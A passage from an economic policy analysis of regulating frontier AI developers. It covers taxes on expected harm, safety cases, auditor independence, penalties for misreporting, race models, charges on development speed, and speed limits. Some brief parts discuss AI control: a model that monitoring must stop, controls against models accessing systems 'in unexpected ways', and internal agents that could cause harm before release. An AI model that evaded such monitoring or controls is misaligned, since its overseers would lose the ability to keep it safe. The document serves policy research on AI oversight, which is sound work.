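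Developers have their own reason to resist verification, because an evaluator who moved from one AI company to the next would learn a good deal that each would prefer to keep from the others. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who make a similar argument about arms control, that agreements are rare because the openness needed to check them can threaten a country's security.

### Safety cases

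A first-best tax requires an estimate of the risk itself, and the most developed method for producing one is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

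Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen apply the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a disaster. If the model is capable, the developer might argue that monitoring and other controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. The developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. The incapability argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve.

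Setting a tax is difficult because the parts of the argument have to be combined into a number. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong in a year: the model attempts something dangerous, the monitor misses it, and the last safeguard fails. If each has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, the risk is 0.1 percent. But a model capable enough to attempt something dangerous may also be harder to monitor. If the second and third failures each have a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 2.5 percent. For a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage, the tax would be $10 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second. A developer could test each safeguard thoroughly and still have no good evidence about how likely they are to fail together.

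A cap on risk can tolerate much more of this uncertainty. If the limit were 1 percent and assessors' estimates ran from 2 to 10 percent, they would all agree that the developer had to stop, but the tax bill would vary fivefold. The AI Futures Project proposes using safety cases this way, with third-party assessors estimating each company's risk and the government capping it. In the project's illustrative example, the cap lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to about 40 percent.

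### How far to rely on a noisy measure

Noisy evidence can still justify a tax, but at a lower rate. The standard linear model of incentives, which Holmström and Milgrom developed in the late 1980s, shows how much lower. Suppose each unit of safety effort spares other people harm worth h, and the developer's tax falls by b for each unit of measured safety. Effort e costs the developer ce²/2, so c measures how quickly further effort becomes more expensive. Measured safety equals true effort plus a random error with variance v. For a developer with risk aversion ρ, the resulting uncertainty in its tax bill is as bad as a sure cost of ρb²v/2.

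The developer adds effort until the next unit costs more than the tax it saves, which happens at e = b/c. Society's gain is the harm avoided, minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the uncertainty:

hb/c − b²/(2c) − ρb²v/2

This is largest when

b = h/(1 + ρcv)

The government should therefore charge the fraction 1/(1 + ρcv) of the marginal harm, which is half if ρcv is 1 and a quarter if it is 3. The gain from the tax shrinks to the same fraction of what a perfect measure would give. If the government ignored the noise and charged the full marginal harm, it would gain nothing when ρcv is 1, and when ρcv is 3 it would lose twice as much as a perfect measure would have gained.

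Better measurement therefore allows a higher charge and also removes some of the uncertainty. If ρcv is 3 and the government averages three equally noisy, independent evaluations, the variance falls to a third and ρcv to 1, so the charge can rise from a quarter of the harm to half. Averaging would achieve much less if all three evaluators relied on the same benchmark, because they would share its errors.

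How much this matters for AI companies depends on ρ. Diversified shareholders care little about random variation in one company's tax bill, so a large listed company might act as if ρ were close to zero. That changes if bad luck could bankrupt the company, and taxes equal to the expected harm of an AI disaster are easily large enough to do so. The rule also assumes that the developer cannot influence the error. If it can raise its score without becoming safer, more evaluations of the same type will not help, and the problem becomes the one Baker described.

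### When misreporting pays

Suppose misreporting saves a developer $100 million and auditors catch it one time in five. The expected penalty is a fifth of the actual one, so the penalty, including the unpaid tax, must exceed $500 million for misreporting to lose money on average. If the developer could pay only $300 million, its expected penalty would be at most $60 million, and it would gain at least $40 million on average by misreporting. Auditors would then have to catch more than one case in three to deter it.

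False accusations make this harder. If auditors wrongly accuse one honest developer in fifty, misreporting raises the chance of a penalty by only 18 percentage points, from 2 to 20 percent. The penalty must then exceed about $556 million, and an honest developer expects to lose $11 million to false accusations. Companies would have good reason to object, and a court might refuse to impose such large penalties on disputed evidence.

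It is usually better to raise the chance of detection. If developers had to keep their logs and three independent teams examined the same return in successive years, each with a one-in-five chance of finding the error, the chance that at least one team would find it would be 49 percent. The necessary penalty would fall to about $205 million, assuming the delay didn't make the penalty seem less serious to developers.

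The sums in a tax on expected harm are about a thousand times larger. A developer that escaped half of a $200 billion default tax would save $100 billion. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion to deter this, and a company with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand could not pay it. For a penalty of $131 billion to be enough, auditors would have to catch more than three cases in four. A default tax with refunds helps somewhat, since the government holds the money while it examines the evidence. Governments can also impose penalties other than fines, such as cutting off a company's supply of chips or prosecuting the executives who signed a false return.

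Timing limits what any penalty can do. In the scenario that Gan models, developers take 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to AI that surpasses human scientists and about 3 months to cover the rest, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in those last months. An annual tax return could therefore be filed after the period of danger it was meant to make safer.

Gan applies the same reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause, where each needs time to respond if the other secretly goes ahead. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it keeps adding chips during the pause. The agreement remains worthwhile for both countries only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile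 for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it remains worthwhile for about 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making. These figures rest on assumed payoffs, but they illustrate why cheap verification is worth having before governments need it.

### Who should pay the auditor

The discussion so far has assumed that auditors are honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

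Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

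Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile if pollution follows a bell curve. The dirtiest plants made the biggest reductions.

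The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. The plants also had a reason to take honest reports seriously, because the regulator could order serious polluters to close, and accurate audits might have changed nothing without such consequences.

Governments could copy most of this for AI. Developers could pay a levy into a pool, and a public body could choose the evaluators. But Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, and far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model. Repeat measurements would also work only for some quantities. A second team can recount chips, reclassify a sample of jobs, recheck the records of a safety procedure or rerun a test on the same version of a model, but it cannot measure the risk of a disaster the way an engineer measures smoke. Two teams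 could produce different risk estimates without either being wrong, so the public body could not pay evaluators for accuracy until many years of experience had shown who tended to be right.

### Audit duties in December 2026

The White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, lets the companies choose their auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing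 their work.

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check whether a company has such controls. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball notes that the administration announced no way of enforcing them.

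Desai criticises the Accord for leaving open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one of them might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls. Desai's own business would benefit if governments acted on this criticism, but the Gujarat results suggest that it is right. The Accord also doesn't require auditors to report their findings in a common form, so the tax office would have no number to compare across companies.

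Congress might go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it could support a pass mark but not a graded tax. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Permanent evaluators whom the companies did not pay could eventually produce comparable ratings, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

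State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not use any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the state caught one violation in five, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, which would deter only developers who stood to save less than that or who feared for their reputation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Incident reports could be counted and taxed, but such a tax would have the same flaw as a charge on near-misses.

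The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supplying information a tax could use. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. With a one-in-five chance of detection, that would deter misreporting worth up to $300 million to the company. A code of practice under the Act also commits signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases, although Meta declined to sign in 2025.

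None of these European duties produces a rating of safety effort, but the Act also requires providers to document how much compute they used to train a model and to notify the Commission when it passes 10²⁵ operations. A tax office could multiply the documented compute by a rate. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is within 30 percent of the true figure. That margin is good enough for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but it would leave $300 million of a $1 billion tax bill in dispute.

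## Why taxing safety does not settle the speed of the race

Even if auditors overcame all these difficulties, and a government could see every developer's real safety effort and require as much of it as it liked, developers would still choose their own speed. Gan explores what they would do by imposing higher safety shares on the three developers in the race model and letting each choose its capability work again.

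| Compute for safety effort | Compute for capability work when racing | Chance of disaster when racing | Chance if capability work had stayed at 50% | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | about 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | about 46% | 4.1% |

Every column comes from Gan's experiment except the fourth, which uses the same equations with capability work held at 50 percent and the faster safety learning.

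In Gan's calibration, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so five times the safety compute makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. If capability work continued at the same pace, this would cut the chance of disaster from 75 to about 46 percent. But developers raise capability work to 75 percent of compute, the most that a 25 percent safety share allows, and the chance of disaster falls only to 53.6 percent.

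### Why safer developers race harder

In this model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers total hazard by at least 8.25 percent. This threshold depends on the interest rate, the number of developers and the contest, but not on safety effort.

Safety effort changes the value of a month of delay in two opposite ways. When people learn faster, each month removes a larger fraction of the hazard still to come, but there is less hazard left to remove. At the racing pace the two effects nearly cancel, and making safety work 10 percent more productive lowers the value of a month by about 2 percent. The value of a month then falls just below the hurdle, so developers speed up. They have to speed up a lot before waiting is worthwhile again, because the value of a month rises only from 8.3 percent when capability work takes half of compute to 8.9 percent when it takes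 three quarters.

Gan finds the same response when safety work becomes more productive without using more compute. With a 25 percent increase in productivity, the chance of disaster would be 63 percent if developers kept their old pace. But they raise capability work to 61 percent of compute, which brings the chance to 66 percent and cancels 26 percent of the reduction in risk. The response cancels 34 percent of the reduction if safety work becomes 50 percent more productive, and 29 percent if its productivity doubles. The earlier estimate that a 14.5 percent safety share would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 58 percent left out this response because it described a developer with no rivals. Jensen and colleagues' race model uses different equations and produced a similar response to a safety credit.

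Safety effort is still worth raising, since developers offset only about a quarter to a third of the gain, but raising it leaves far more danger than a rule on speed would. If a common rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, perhaps because foreign rivals would otherwise catch up, the best common pace would lower the chance of disaster to 47 percent with safety effort still at 5 percent of compute. In this calibration, one year's delay lowers the risk more than a fivefold increase in safety effort by developers who keep racing.

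### What the Accord leaves alone

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord, which asks companies for controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Each developer therefore faces the same hurdle as before, and Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. The Accord's audits could reduce the danger by increasing safety effort, and the experiment gives a rough upper limit on that reduction. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety effort, let alone 25 percent of compute.

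The Accord's text suggests that Congress might eventually turn the agreed steps into law. That would make the audits binding but still let each company choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, since each developer would gain by breaking it. Gan notes that the companies' plan to meet regularly to set safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to delay their products would presumably raise more. A government limit or charge wouldn't require such an agreement.

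Gan finds one other way to slow the race to the common-rule pace, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's work would also advance everyone's models equally, so the developer would bear the full hazard of what it added. In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A delayed release would give the publisher a head start, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

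### The price of a month

The same model gives the size of the missing charge on speed. Let V be the value of a month. A developer that finishes a month earlier bears V/N of extra hazard, where N is the number of developers. It gains r from being paid sooner and κπ(N−1)/N from better odds of winning, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the government charges c for each month, the developer stops speeding up when

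V/N + c = r + κπ(N−1)/N

Under the common rule, developers go at the pace where V equals r. Putting r in place of V gives the charge that would lead each of them to choose that pace:

c = r(N−1)/N + κπ(N−1)/N

With three developers, r at 0.25 percent and κπ at 3.75 percent, the first term is 0.17 percent and the second is 2.5 percent, so the charge is about 2.7 percent of a developer's expected payoff per month of early finish. A developer expecting $1 trillion would pay roughly $27 billion for each month it finishes early, with less than $2 billion of that for the hazard externality and $25 billion for the contest.

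The hazard part of the charge is small because it applies at the common-rule pace, where another month of delay removes very little hazard. At the racing pace, a month of delay is worth 8.25 percent, of which the two rivals' share is 5.5 percent. A charge that tracked the hazard would therefore start high and fall as developers slowed down. With a flat hazard charge of 0.17 percent and no contest charge, developers would still use about 40 percent of their compute for capability work. A flat contest charge of 2.5 percent alone would lower the chance of disaster to 12 percent, and adding the 0.17 percent hazard charge would lower it to 6 percent.

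The formula compares finishing one month earlier with finishing one month later, so it could fail for larger changes, but it still holds for a developer considering going much faster. In this calibration, a month's head start is worth most when the developers are level. A developer that is already a year ahead gains only about 2.1 percent in the contest from one more month, less than the 2.5 percent the charge assumes, while the danger it creates keeps growing. So if speeding up by one month isn't worthwhile, speeding up by several isn't either.

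The charge fails for a developer considering a much slower pace if the government pays 2.7 percent for every month of delay without limit. A developer a year behind its rivals has less to lose by falling further back. It loses about 2.1 percent in the contest and 0.25 percent in interest from another month of delay, which is less than the payment, so it would do best never to finish. The charge must therefore stop at the date when the common rule would have developers finish, month 69 in the calibration, with no payment for further delay.

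The size of the charge depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. Gan's other calibrations give these figures, in percent of the expected payoff per month:

| Assumption changed | Hazard part | Contest part | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Racing developers use 25% of compute for capability work, not 50% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
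| Full-speed chance of disaster is 25%, not 75% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The contest part varies so much because Gan fits it to the assumed racing speed, and developers need a smaller incentive to go that fast when the race is less dangerous. The contest part is larger than the hazard part when the chance of disaster at full speed is above about 19 percent.

### What a charge on speed would have to observe

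A developer that finished in 18 months would be 51 months early, and at 2.7 percent a month its bill would exceed its whole expected payoff. The government would have to collect the money during development, so it would need to measure each developer's progress before it finished.

Developers have begun to discuss pretraining loss as a measure that might serve. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is often expressed as "perplexity". In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent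 research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

A tax on loss would therefore miss a good deal of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates the size of the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. On these figures, even freezing perplexity completely would leave progress at about half its original pace, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the estimate carries over directly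 to the most advanced models, whose developers would put more work into the later stages of training if a limit blocked progress in the first.

Companies also calculate the measure differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more pieces than OpenAI does, so each piece is easier to predict and Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Ivanov corrects for this, and a tax office could too, but it would be harder to stop a developer from deliberately making its loss look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

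The government would also have to estimate how much a head start matters in the race, because it cannot measure this directly. If a head start mattered 20 percent more than the government believed, a charge of 2.7 percent would no longer cancel the private gain from speed. Developers would settle where a month of delay is worth about 1.75 percent, and the chance of disaster would be between 12 and 33 percent instead of the government's target of 6 percent.

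### Hidden capabilities

The best models inside a company may be months ahead of those it has released. Fudenberg and Koh study how this affects two firms that could otherwise keep each other from racing. In a variant of their model, a firm's rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and restrained firms keep pace with it. A firm that secretly goes at top speed builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of top speed and the lag is six months, the secret racer gains the equivalent of three months' work at top speed. Its rival can then start racing too, but it cannot close the gap.

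Whether firms can hold back from racing depends on the danger. If the danger is low, they never hold back, however quickly each would notice the other racing. If it is high enough, restraint is possible however long noticing takes, because neither firm wants to run ahead of safety. In between, firms can hold back only if each would notice the other racing soon enough. With the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and a constant danger in the middle range, racing is worth about 14 percent less than restraint if the rival sees it at once, and about 4 percent more if the rival never finds out.

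Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. Transparency would make restraint possible but not guarantee it, because it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag. Their variant also assumes that an AI model causes no harm until its developer deploys it. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents that companies already use in their own research, so hidden progress may be worse than the variant implies.

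A tax due when a company releases a model could accidentally lengthen the lag before release, because the company could postpone payment by keeping the model to itself and using it to build the next one. Rivals would then know less about each other and find it harder to slow down. To avoid this, the tax would have to depend on internal capability, which outsiders currently learn about mostly from the companies themselves.

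### A limit on speed instead of a price

Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap limits speed directly. A firm pays nothing up to the cap and may not exceed it, which is equivalent to an infinite tax on any speed above it.

The limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case even when the firm knows more than the regulator. A firm that stays below the limit has usually learned something that would have made the public more cautious too, so the regulator loses nothing by letting it go slowly. If the firm wants to go faster than the limit, the limit stops it.

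Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to revise partway through. To keep the guarantee, a policy must let the firm go up to the limit without a net penalty, so a charge on each month of speed below the limit would lack it. A regulator that announced such a charge might later be tempted to change it, and a firm that expected this would take it into account. The limit still works if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, as it does in Gan's race.

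The charge derived from Gan's model ends up close to a speed limit. Since the government pays nothing for finishing after month 69, it can safely set the charge too high. Developers would then all finish at month 69, and the government wouldn't need to know how strong the contest was. A charge that is too low lets the race resume, so a government uncertain about the contest would sensibly set a very high one.

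A tax normally lets a careful developer go faster than a careless one, but that advantage is slight here. Only the hazard part of the charge depends on how dangerous the developer is, and that part is 0.17 of the 2.67 percent owed each month. A developer that posed no danger would still owe 2.5 percent a month for the contest.

Limits are also hard to monitor. Gan's common rule allows each developer to use only 0.06 percent of its compute for capability work, while safety effort takes 5 percent. If a developer used a twentieth of its safety compute for capability work and still reported it as safety, it would do five times the permitted amount of capability work. If all three developers did this, the chance of disaster would roughly double, to about 12 percent. Limits on measured capability would avoid this relabelling but would be subject to the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Koh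 and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their model also has only one firm. In a race, developers would probably always push against the limit, and the regulator would learn less about the danger from their choices.

### How much depends on the model

Gan holds safety effort fixed and assumes that developers earn nothing from customers until the race ends. The racing response to more safety effort depends on these assumptions. When safety takes 25 percent of compute and capability work takes 75, none is left for customers. A real company would keep some for them because it needs revenue to buy chips, so the response is probably too strong. Even with no response, the chance of disaster would be about 46 percent, against 4 percent under the common rule, so the comparison between safety effort and speed still holds.

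The result also holds in a less dangerous race. In Gan's companion study, the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 14 percent when a single developer takes extra safety compute from customers and uses more of it early. A common rule on speed lowers it from the same 25 percent to 3.8 percent. The two policies burden customers in different ways, so these figures compare only their effects on safety, not their overall merit.

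Each developer in the race also picks a fixed share of compute for capability work. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can instead react to each other, and they slow down without a tax if the danger is high enough. If real developers watch each other closely, the right charge may be smaller than 2.7 percent, or unnecessary. This objection weakens as developers see less of each other's progress.

The charge of 2.7 percent should not be taken as an estimate, because the scenario's inputs are judgements. A less dangerous race lowers it to 0.5 percent. The finding that the contest accounts for most of the charge is more robust, but it would not hold either if the race were safe enough.

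The benchmark also leaves out customers and the public. As the companion study explains, slowing down hurts customers by delaying both better models and the compute that capability work would free for them at the end. In the meantime, however, the common rule gives customers about 95 percent of compute, though on older models.

Counting the public and customers hardly changes the charge. If a disaster did unlimited harm to the public, the charge would rise from 2.67 to 2.75 percent a month, a developer's entire gain from finishing a month sooner. If customers instead lost 1 percent of the industry's value with each month of delay, the charge would fall to about 2.3 percent. The date before which the government collects the charge would move later in the first case and earlier in the second, but the formula for the charge does not give that date.
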